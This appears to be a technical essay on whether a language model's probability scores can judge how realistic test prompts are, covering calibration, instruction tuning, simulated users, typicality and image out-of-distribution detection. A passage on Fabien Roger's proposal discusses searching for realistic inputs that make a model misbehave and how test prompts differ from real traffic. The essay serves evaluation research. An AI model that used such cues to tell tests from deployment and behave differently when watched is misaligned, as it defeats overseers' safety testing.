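Another way to check a model's probabilities is to compare real text with text sampled from the model. If the model matched its language, it would assign both the same probability per word, on average. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that every model tested failed this check. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but its uncertainty over its own long generations corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, a gap of 1.4 bits per step. A Transformer (the neural network design that GPT-2 also uses) trained on a news corpus had a smaller gap, from 28.1 to 34.7.

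They also showed that a very accurate next-word predictor can have this problem. For example, a model might predict 400-word texts perfectly, except that before each word it has a 1 in 400 chance of switching permanently to random words. On real text, this flaw raises the model's total log loss by at most 1.44 bits over 400 words, which is too little for almost any benchmark to detect. Yet about 63% of the texts the model generates end in nonsense.

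A researcher who samples test inputs from such a model will get mostly nonsense, but scoring existing messages with it will work much better, because the probability it misplaces is spread over an enormous number of nonsense texts and each gets only a tiny share. Drift is therefore a strong reason to distrust generated inputs, but only indirect evidence against using scores to judge realism.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on four newer families of open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a programming solution, and sampled continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' uncertainty over their own continuations rose steadily, while the surprisal of the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly.

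Larger models did only slightly better on prose. Across the families, the error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger had about 89% as much error. The two newest families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, improved faster, with an exponent of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. If that trend continued, a model 100 times larger would still have about 55% as much error on prose and 20% as much on code.

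Cao and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the many rare words and ideas in text. However much text a model is trained on, some of these will have appeared in its training data only once. When the model generates one, it has little basis for predicting what follows, and its mistakes become part of the context for later predictions. Prose has a longer tail of rare items than code, which is consistent with the difference in exponents. LeBrun and colleagues also found the largest errors on rare material, although they used a quite different method.

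Developers make long outputs coherent by suppressing improbable tokens during sampling or by further training. Both methods reduce the drift, but Cao and colleagues found that they also make human text less probable under the model. In the largest instruction-tuned models, uncertainty fell too far, to below the surprisal of human text. Deployed models have had this further training, so the accuracy of their input likelihoods needs separate evidence.

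### Training that skips the user's words

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. Developers usually turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on example conversations. The training loss, in its general form, weights the user's words and the reply separately.

loss = − sum over examples of [ λₚ log p(user's words) + λᵣ log p(reply | user's words) ]

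In the standard method, λₚ is 0 and λᵣ is 1, so training does not reward the model for predicting what the user wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches this method because an assistant should learn to answer questions, not to predict or memorise them. This is sensible for building an assistant, but it means that nothing in this stage of training keeps p(x) close to how often x occurs in any set of inputs.

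Leaving the user's words out of the training loss still changes their probabilities, because the same weights predict both sides of the conversation. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, compared models before and after standard instruction tuning on Tülu-v2, a public collection of examples. The prompts' average log-probability per token fell, even though the prompts came from the training examples. The probability of the replies mostly stayed about the same.

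They also trained models with other weights. The standard loss did not give the best average benchmark score in any of 15 combinations of model and training data, and a non-zero weight on the prompt was best in 43 of 75 more specific comparisons. The Llama and Gemma models gave prompts a higher probability when tuned with the best weights than after standard tuning. Two assistants built from the same base model could therefore give the same user message quite different probabilities if their developers chose different weights to improve benchmark scores.

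Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, report figures that seem to suggest the opposite. They measured the perplexity of real user messages from WildChat and a separate collection, PRISM, scoring each message with and without a general statement of what the user wanted.

| Model | WildChat | WildChat, intent stated | PRISM | PRISM, intent stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.7 | 29.1 | 84.0 | 53.5 |
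| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 26.1 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.3 | 48.1 | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.2 | 21.4 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.6 | 4.3 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

Without a stated intent, the instruction-tuned models predict user messages far better than their base versions do. The two results are hard to reconcile fully because they come from different messages and different training recipes. Format may explain part of the conflict. A base model has had little or no training on the markers that separate chat turns, and the 8B base model does much worse on WildChat than the 1B one, which is odd if the figures mainly reflect knowledge of how people write. Instruction tuning can greatly raise or lower the likelihood of user messages, and the standard loss alone isn't enough to predict which.

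Many developers then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its replies earn higher scores from people, other models or automatic checks. The reward is for the replies, so this stage also doesn't train p(x) to match the frequency of user messages. It can still change p(x), because the model uses the same weights to produce replies and to assign probabilities to inputs.

### What chat models produce as user messages

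Even so, a chat model can produce plausible user messages. A chat template uses fixed markers to show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the markers that open a user's turn, and the models continued the text by writing a user's request. Repeating this produced four million requests without any example questions to start from. It worked even for models whose tuning had not trained them to predict the user's words. Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to implicit memory of the requests in the tuning data.

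In principle, such samples show directly which inputs a chat model assigns high probability to. The Magpie samples are slightly distorted because Xu and colleagues used several sampling settings to increase variety. Only a tenth of the three million requests from the smaller model were drawn from its unmodified probabilities.

The requests look sensible, but their mix is unlike any real traffic described so far. A Llama 3 model labelled more than half of them as seeking information. A safety classifier flagged about 0.01% of the collection as sexual content, whereas sexual role-play alone made up 12% of the WildChat sample described earlier. Differences in classifiers and categories, and WildChat's unusual population of users, are unlikely to explain a factor of 1,000. The gap more likely arises because the samples reflect the tuning examples that developers choose, and developers have little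 reason to include much sexual content.

Length also varies less in the synthetic Magpie data than in WildChat. Counting the request and reply together, a Magpie turn from the smaller model averages 426 tokens with a standard deviation of 217, while a WildChat turn averages 727 with a standard deviation of 819. People send both one-word messages and entire documents, and Magpie has fewer of these extremes.

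Researchers often ask an assistant model to play a user. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this poorly, even when told to spread its request over several turns, keep it short and make occasional typing errors. An AI-text detector gave its messages an average human-likeness score of 3%, compared with 90% for real users' messages. GPT-4o also rarely ended a conversation at the right point.

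Their alternative, UserLM-8b, starts from a base model and learns to predict the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations, in effect reversing the usual masking. The table shows the effect on p(x). On PRISM, which wasn't in its training data, UserLM-8b is better than the instruction-tuned model of the same size by about 1.4 bits per token, or 72 bits for a 50-token message.

UserLM-8b also writes more like a user. Its vocabulary is as varied as that of real users, and it repeats the wording of its assigned intent in 2.7% of cases by an overlap measure, compared with 1.7% for people and 7.7% for GPT-4o. Its detector score is 80%, still below that of people. This difference affects test results. As an assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6 on a set of mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 when UserLM-8b did.

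Using a larger assistant did not make up for a lack of training on user messages, as the 8B instruction-tuned model predicted PRISM users slightly worse than the 1B one. User models trained from an instruction-tuned model also ended up worse than those trained from a base model. A model trained on user messages is therefore a better choice for estimating their likelihood than the most capable assistant available, although its estimates will still reflect the particular users in its training data.

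### One message, many scores

An input's likelihood depends on its context, which includes the template and any stated intent. At the average surprisal per token on PRISM, a 50-token message would score about 325 bits under the 8B base model and 267 under its instruction-tuned version. UserLM-8b would give it 195 bits without a stated intent and 145 with one. All four are legitimate measures of the message's probability, so a figure means little unless the researcher also reports the model and everything that preceded the message.

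The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, also affects the probability a model assigns to an input. Xu and colleagues could make Llama 3 generate mathematics problems, or requests in Chinese, just by describing the chatbot's purpose in the system prompt. A Chinese message that is improbable after an empty system prompt can be ordinary after one that describes a Chinese-language assistant. If the evaluator knows the real system prompt, including it adds information about the product that the corpus lacks. If the evaluator leaves it out or invents one, the score applies to a different deployment.

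Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a message gives the probability that a message begins with those words. To get the probability of exactly that message, a researcher must also include the probability of the marker that closes the turn, just as the restaurant query in the opening example needed an end-of-sentence token. Leaving out the marker affects the estimate most for short messages. For example, many requests start with "Fix this", but far fewer consist of only those two words.

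Models differ in their tokenisation, the way they divide text into tokens, so their perplexities per token are not comparable. Suppose two models both give a message 200 bits of surprisal. If one divides it into 50 tokens and the other into 40, their perplexities are 16 and 32, although they consider the message equally probable. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

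The usual calculation also underestimates a text's probability because a model can usually build the same text from several sequences of tokens. "Spreadsheet" might be one token, or "spread" followed by "sheet", or eleven letters. The exact probability is the sum over all of these sequences, but the usual calculation includes only the one that the tokeniser produces. If that sequence has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and the alternatives add up to 2⁻²³, ignoring them underestimates the text's log probability by only 0.17 bits. The error could be larger for misspellings, names and computer code, where no single sequence dominates as much.

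*Transducing Language Models* (2026) describes how to convert a model over tokens into one over bytes or whole words, which deals with both problems. The exact sum usually takes too much computation, so the method keeps the most probable sequences and drops the rest up to a chosen threshold. At the strictest thresholds, some models could not process all the test paragraphs. For most realism scores, the remaining error is probably much smaller than the effect of choosing a different template or model.

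### Calibration about answers is a different matter

Claims that language models are "well calibrated" usually concern their answers. Researchers give the model multiple-choice questions and compare the probability it assigns to each option with how often options given that probability are correct. They usually summarize the result with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of similar probabilities.

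ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

By this measure, base models often do well and further training often makes them worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports results for six more recent open models on MMLU. The average calibration error was 6% for the base models and 19% for their instruction-tuned versions. Adding the chat template raised it to 22%.

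They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the user supplied the same answer. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. Templates therefore affect a model's judgements about a text as well as the probability it assigns to that text.

The evidence on how training affects calibration is more mixed than these figures suggest. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) asked models to predict people's incomes from survey data, a task where even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain. Base and instruction-tuned models were both poorly calibrated, but the base models' scores clustered around 50%, while the instruction-tuned models often gave scores close to 0 or 1. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language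 Generation* (2024) compared free-form answers by their meaning and concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the harm from instruction tuning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that calibration about the meaning of answers should emerge from cross-entropy training, provided the model can easily predict which kinds of answer it will give. The argument does not apply after reinforcement learning, or when the model reasons at length before answering. Still, post-training does not always worsen calibration, even for answers. For models trained to reason, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that calibration on trivia questions got worse after fine-tuning on examples alone or reinforcement learning alone, but improved after both together.

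These experiments take the question as given and check the model's probabilities for what follows it, so they don't test p(x). A model could be perfectly calibrated on every exam question and still have no useful estimate of how often users send exam questions. The results are relevant to the deployment verdict, because that verdict is an answer to a question about a text.

Calibration about inputs is harder to check because most long messages arrive only once, so their individual frequencies can't be measured. Researchers can still check it for kinds of messages. They can sample many messages from a model, as Xu and colleagues did, using the service's real system prompt and the model's unmodified probabilities, and compare how common each kind is in the samples and in the service's logs.

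## Why the most probable inputs are not the typical ones

If a model's p(x) matched the deployment distribution exactly, sorting inputs by p(x) would rank them correctly by frequency. It would still be a poor way to rank them by realism, because the most probable individual inputs can look quite unlike the ones that usually arrive.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any particular run with ten tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, which is 3.5 billion times smaller. Yet someone who tosses the coin should expect about ten tails, because 17 trillion different runs have exactly ten, with a combined probability of 13%, and only one run has none.

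The textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003) prints 15 randomly generated runs of this kind. Each contains between 7 and 16 instances of the rarer outcome, and their surprisals range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits. The run of all heads has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits.

The typical set contains the runs whose surprisal is close to the average. For N tosses, a run x belongs to it if

| surprisal(x) / N − H | < β

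where H is the average surprisal of one toss, here 0.469 bits, and β is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. With 100 tosses and a β of 0.29, the surprisal must be within 29 bits of 46.9. Every run with 1 to 19 tails qualifies, and these runs hold 99.8% of the probability. The run of all heads is just outside, because its surprisal is too *low*.

A typicality test therefore rejects an input whose probability is either much higher or much lower than expected. Researchers have tried such tests on both images and text. Ranking by likelihood penalizes only low probability, so it puts the all-heads sequence at the top.

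Typical runs aren't all about equally probable, though, and MacKay warns against reading the theory that way. In this example, a run with one tail is 2⁵⁷ times as probable as a run with 19. All heads is still the best guess if you have to name one exact run in advance. The test also measures only total surprisal, so ten tails in a row followed by 90 heads passes as easily as ten scattered tails, although most people would suspect that somebody had swapped the coin.

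In chat traffic, the equivalent of all heads is probably a message like "hello". Users do send it, but a test suite made up of greetings would not resemble real traffic, just as 100 heads does not resemble an ordinary run of coin flips.

Unlike coin tosses, the tokens of a message depend on one another. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues that a similar property still holds for the perplexity of long texts that a language model generates, but leaves open how much the typical sets of different models overlap. The property concerns the model's own text, so testing whether a message is typical of *users* requires the average surprisal of real messages.

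### Situation, wording and incidental detail

The chain rule works for the parts of a prompt as well as for its tokens. One useful split is

surprisal(prompt) = surprisal(situation) + surprisal(wording, given the situation) + surprisal(incidental detail, given both)

A prompt can be improbable because of its situation, such as a failed overnight backup, because of how the user or the software words it, or because of incidental details such as file names, order numbers and times. A language model's probability for the prompt combines all three, so a researcher who sees only that probability can't tell which one made the prompt improbable.

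Linguists have the same problem when they use probability to study grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely its message is and whether the writer expressed it grammatically. An ungrammatical sentence with a common message can therefore be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare one. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people seldom mention several moons.

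To address this, they compare sentences that convey nearly the same message. Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect versions rose and fell together, as expected if the message largely determines both. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning. In the English pairs, the correct version had the higher probability about 80% of the time.

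Two drafts of a test prompt resemble such a pair if they describe the same situation with the same details. The difference in their likelihoods then mostly reflects the wording, and is reasonable evidence about which wording is more common. If one draft is about a failed backup and the other about a chemical leak, the difference reflects how often people write about those topics much more than it reflects the wording. Even when the drafts describe the same situation, the comparison is only an analogy, since grammar is a simpler property than realism.

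Incidental detail can outweigh both other terms. Suppose a server-management agent receives a log with ten timestamps, each giving the time of day to the millisecond. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so if all are equally likely, one timestamp has a surprisal of log₂ 86,400,000, or about 26.4 bits. Ten unrelated timestamps add about 264 bits. In many logs the timestamps are related, and if each event follows within a second of the last, the total is closer to 116 bits. That is still far more than the 15 bits of the entire restaurant query in the opening example.

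None of this makes the log less realistic, since real logs are full of such times. Suppose an evaluator deletes the times, and only one real log in a thousand has none. The rarity of such logs would lower the stripped log's probability under a perfect model by only 10 bits. If the original had ten unrelated times, the stripped log would still be 2²⁵⁴ times as probable. Those probabilities would match the real frequencies, because each exact set of times almost never recurs, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the stripped log is more realistic.

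### Roger's objection to both usual criteria

Timestamps are also the main example in *Project*, a research proposal by Fabien Roger from April 2025. People who search for realistic inputs that make a model misbehave usually require an input either to be likely under a model of user messages or to look realistic. Roger argues that neither criterion is right.

Likelihood is a poor test of whether an input is realistic because real inputs contain a lot of unpredictable detail, which makes them improbable. Judging inputs by whether they look realistic has the opposite problem, because it can accept inputs that would almost certainly never occur. For example, a searcher could keep the text of an agent's log fixed and try many combinations of timestamps. Roger would not be shocked if some combination made the model behave badly, since image classifiers have a comparable weakness to small, deliberately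 chosen changes. The log would look ordinary, but a real server would almost certainly never produce those exact times.

A typicality test doesn't solve this problem either. The chosen timestamps have the same surprisal as any others, so the log is as typical as it was before the search. The evaluator needs to know what share of all such logs would cause the bad behaviour, and can't learn that from the surprisal or appearance of one log.

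The difficulty doesn't depend on timestamps. Roger gave davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, examples from AdvBench, a set of short harmful requests, and looked at the probability of a further request from the set. It was on the order of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. In a million draws from the same distribution, the expected number of copies of that exact prompt is

10⁶ × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.001

Suppose a search finds one such prompt that makes the target give a harmful reply. If one in a thousand requests of this kind has the same effect, a million draws will produce around 1,000 harmful replies. If only that one prompt does, a million draws will almost certainly produce none. The prompt has the same likelihood in both cases. A cut-off strict enough to exclude it would also exclude most of the other requests in the set, including any that cause failures regularly.

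Roger proposes searching only inputs that a model of users generates from a limited range of random seeds, which restricts how much choice the searcher has.

### What averaging over tokens repairs

Perplexity corrects for length, as the restaurant queries in the opening example showed, but not for incidental detail. Unpredictable tokens raise the average surprisal per token as well as the total. Suppose the server log has 140 tokens of ordinary text at 2 bits each, plus 60 timestamp tokens totaling 264 bits. The average is 2.72 bits per token, or a perplexity of 6.6. Without the timestamps the perplexity is 4, so the stripped log again gets the better score.

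Averaging also lets a prompt writer improve the score by adding predictable text. Another 200 tokens of boilerplate at 0.1 bits each would lower the log's perplexity to 2.7 without removing any timestamps. Repetition is especially effective. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones, became more probable each time they recurred.

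Hu and colleagues tested how much such corrections help with grammar. They pooled correct and incorrect sentences without pairing them, and compared raw log-probability with four adjusted scores. The best two were the average log-probability per token and a version that also subtracts the log of each token's general frequency, so that a rare name lowers a sentence's score less. But no score separated correct from incorrect sentences with an AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The sentences still said different things, and averaging cannot remove the effect of that on their probability.

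A better correction for incidental detail would compare each token's surprisal with the expected surprisal at that point. In the milliseconds of a timestamp, all ten digits are about equally probable, so the expected surprisal of each digit is about 3.3 bits. Whichever digit appears will have close to that surprisal, so the timestamp no longer makes the log seem less realistic. Some detectors of AI-written text use a very similar correction.

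### Human text against model text

Human writing is usually far less probable under a language model than the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents and compared the human continuations with 5,000 passages from each of several generation methods. The human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Beam search, which approximates the most probable text by keeping the most probable partial continuations at each step, produced text with a perplexity of 1.5. Over 200 tokens, this difference makes the beam-search text about 610 bits more probable. However, 29% of the beam-search passages got stuck in repetitive loops, compared with 0.3% of the human ones.

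"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that human-written text is not the most probable text because of a property of human language. People avoid stating the obvious, and a text in which every word is as predictable as possible would tell its reader very little. This is a form of reporting bias that operates within a sentence.

GPT-2 is an old model, and assistants don't normally use beam search, but the gap persists in more recent work. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured two Llama models and found median perplexities of 7.04 and 5.44 on human-written responses, against 1.32 and 1.21 on the models' own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared steps of mathematical reasoning written by people and by models, and the model-written steps had lower perplexity under all three scoring models. Restyling the human steps did not make them as predictable, so the gap seems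 to come partly from what people say next, as well as how they phrase it.

Detectors of AI-written text use this difference. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) note that model-written text tends to have low perplexity, but show why perplexity alone is a poor detector. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Under the open model Falcon, the result had a higher perplexity than the average for human text. Falcon scored the text without the prompt, so the subject was very improbable, even though the wording was predictable given the subject.

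Their Binoculars score corrects for this.

B = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity

The cross-perplexity is based on the average surprisal we would expect if a second, closely related model had chosen each next token. An odd subject or a random number raises both parts of the fraction, so most of its effect cancels. Human text scores around 1 on average, and the method labels anything below about 0.9 as machine-written. The capybara passage scores 0.73. On three collections of news, stories and student essays, the method identified over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while mislabelling 0.01% of the human ones. The ChatGPT texts came from GPT-3.5, but the method is still in use, for example in *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters.

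Two of the method's failures matter for realism scores. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. They may also have memorised widely published safety tests. Random strings of tokens average about 1.35, further from the machine range than human writing is, so high surprisal doesn't prove that a human wrote the text.

The most relevant evidence concerns user messages. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models write the next user turn in real conversations, then scored the real and generated turns under the same model. The table gives the perplexities for three pairs of models on Reddit threads and WildChat.

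| Model | Reddit, human | Reddit, model's own | WildChat, human | WildChat, model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruct | 32.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 23.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B, instruct | 13.4 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

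On Reddit, all three instruction-tuned models give their own turns a lower perplexity than the human turns. For Qwen the difference is 3.5 bits per token, or about 177 bits over a 50-token message. An evaluator who generated test prompts with Qwen and then used its perplexity to select for realism would choose the synthetic messages over the real ones.

Models do not always assign higher probability to their own turns than to human ones. On WildChat, the human turns are more probable under the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models. They are also more probable under the base models on both collections, although four Qwen base models assigned higher probability to their own turns in a third set of conversations, about travel planning. Kang and colleagues say the base models score human and generated text nearly alike. This slightly understates the difference, since the base models' own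 turns have roughly twice the perplexity of the human ones on WildChat.

They also scored each model's turns only under that same model, so the table doesn't show how a base model would score a chat model's test prompts. The results from Hans and colleagues and from *RealMath-Eval* suggest that such prompts would often have low perplexity under other models too. An auditor's prompt about a strange scenario could still have high perplexity, as the capybara passage did. Low perplexity can favour synthetic test prompts over real messages, depending on the scoring model, the writer and the subject.

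One exchange from the travel-planning conversations shows an error that instruction-tuned models tend to make when playing the user. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the human and the base model both answered that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model said it was good and then immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe during the pandemic, which were among the preferences in its instructions. Across model families, instruction-tuned models expressed three to seven times as many of their assigned preferences per turn as people or base models did. A scorer that has those instructions in its context can easily predict a turn that restates them.

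An evaluator could use human text as the reference for the typicality test, and look for inputs about as probable as real messages instead of the most probable inputs. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's unmodified probabilities, the text had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text, so a test centred on the model's own samples would have rejected human writing as too predictable. Even with human text as the reference, tuning makes the test easy to pass. The researchers brought several sampling methods close to the human figure by adjusting one setting, and some of these still produced incoherent text.

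## What happened when likelihood was used to detect unfamiliar data

Using likelihood as a measure of realism assumes that a model gives low probability to inputs unlike its training data. Christopher Bishop relied on the same assumption in 1994, when he proposed checking a neural network's inputs against a model of its training data and distrusting those with low density. This seemed impractical for images until generative models improved, and even then the results were often worse than guessing.

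Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. The image experiments are simple because everyone agrees which images are unfamiliar. They also show several ways likelihood can fail, some of which apply to text.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on one set of images and scored images from another. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The scores are in bits per dimension, an image's surprisal divided by the number of values that make it up.

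| Model trained on | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images | The same unfamiliar images, under a model trained on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

In both rows the unfamiliar images have lower surprisal, by more than one bit per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so under the model trained on CIFAR-10, the average house-number image has about 3,300 bits less surprisal than the average CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so a few odd images don't explain the gap. A model trained on celebrity faces also assigned lower surprisal to house numbers than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, assigned lower surprisal to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. But a model trained on house numbers does not assign lower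 surprisal to CIFAR-10.

The figures in the table come from Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a model that turns images into random noise through reversible steps. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of model. One of them, PixelCNN, calculates likelihood much as a language model does, by predicting each value from the preceding ones and multiplying the probabilities. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped either.

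The last column helps explain the result. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) applies the earlier split of cross-entropy to unfamiliar data. If the data have distribution Q, their average surprisal under a model p is H(Q), the entropy of Q, plus D(Q ‖ p), the penalty for using the wrong model. A model trained on house numbers averages 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so their entropy can't be higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model's 2.389 bits must therefore include a penalty of at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. House numbers are so predictable that even with this penalty, their surprisal stays well below that of animals and vehicles.

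### Why simple images score so well

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they fall in the middle of the range the model covers. For a restricted version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that house numbers will have the higher likelihood whatever parameters the model learns. It also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

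Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested the more general idea that likelihood mostly measures complexity. They started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour. As the images became simpler, their likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily. They also compressed images from many datasets with ordinary lossless compressors. For CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9, so file size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the models' likelihoods did.

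Their correction is to subtract the compressed size from the surprisal, with both in bits per dimension.

S(x) = surprisal(x) − compressed size(x)

A high score means the image is harder for the model to predict than its complexity would suggest. With a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.083 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. But for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, the AUROC rose only from 0.526 to 0.535, and for TinyImageNet it fell from 0.642 to 0.589. Telling carefully written test prompts from real messages is probably more like telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 than like telling house numbers from CIFAR-10.

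Complexity helps describe which images get high likelihood, but doesn't explain how a model predicts unfamiliar images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examined how flows do this. At each step, part of a flow predicts some pixels from the others, often in a checkerboard pattern where every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, in images of both clothing and handwritten digits. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore predict the hidden pixels in digits accurately, and gave those images high likelihood.

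If this explanation is right, making it harder to copy from neighbouring pixels should reduce the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside the flow so that they could pass on less information. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits, although a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. They also trained flows on the outputs of an image-recognition network, which summarise what a picture shows, instead of on pixels. Of these, the flows trained on faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.73 against house numbers, which is better than chance but modest for such different pictures.

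A language model can also predict much of a text from nearby words, without using what the text is about. Set phrases, the second half of a bracketed expression and repeated file names are easy to predict even in an unfamiliar document. Modern language models use far more distant context than these flows did, so the comparison is loose, but the entropy identity applies to them unchanged. A template that is highly predictable once it has begun can have low surprisal even if nobody has ever sent it to the service.

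### Whether the distribution or the model is at fault

These findings don't show whether a perfect model would make the same mistake. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that it could in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The CIFAR-10 model never generates anything like a house number, and they compared this to how the most probable single outcome can lie outside the typical set. Their typicality test compares the average surprisal of a batch of images with that of the training images.

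With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly rejecting only 1% of familiar batches. It did much worse when the two averages were close. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing images, it rejected just 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected only about a fifth of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. A whole test suite can be tested as a batch, but someone deciding whether a single prompt is realistic has only that prompt to test.

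Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models instead. They find it implausible that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would ever produce a house number. If so, the correct probability of a house number is zero, and any higher figure is an estimation error. They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For many tosses of a coin biased towards heads, one could replace a single sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence, and the new set would be the same size but have a slightly higher total probability.

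Even a small error in a model's probabilities can make unfamiliar data look as likely as real data. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, a service receives a million different messages, all equally often, and there are 100 others that nobody ever sends. A model moves one ten-thousandth of its probability from the real messages to the other 100, divided equally among them. Each of the 100 now has a probability of one in a million, slightly higher than that of any real message. The average surprisal of the real messages rises by only 0.00014 bits, too little to notice in an ordinary measurement of perplexity. The model would also generate a message that nobody sends only once in 10,000 samples, so it would look excellent by the usual standards.

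LeBrun and colleagues saw a similar effect in their artificial language, where models gave too little probability to real sentences and too much to damaged ones. Training on likelihood does little to prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any model, there is another that gives the training images exactly the same density and gives any chosen set of other images an arbitrarily high density. Where the leftover probability goes depends on the model's design and training procedure.

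*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a third explanation, based on the difference between density and probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume. Suppose a model divides its probability between two regions that are the same size except that one is 10,000 times thinner in one direction. If the thin region has one-thousandth of the probability, its density is about ten times higher than the other's, yet only one sample in 1,000 comes from it. Simple images have fewer ways to vary, so they can occupy very thin regions like this.

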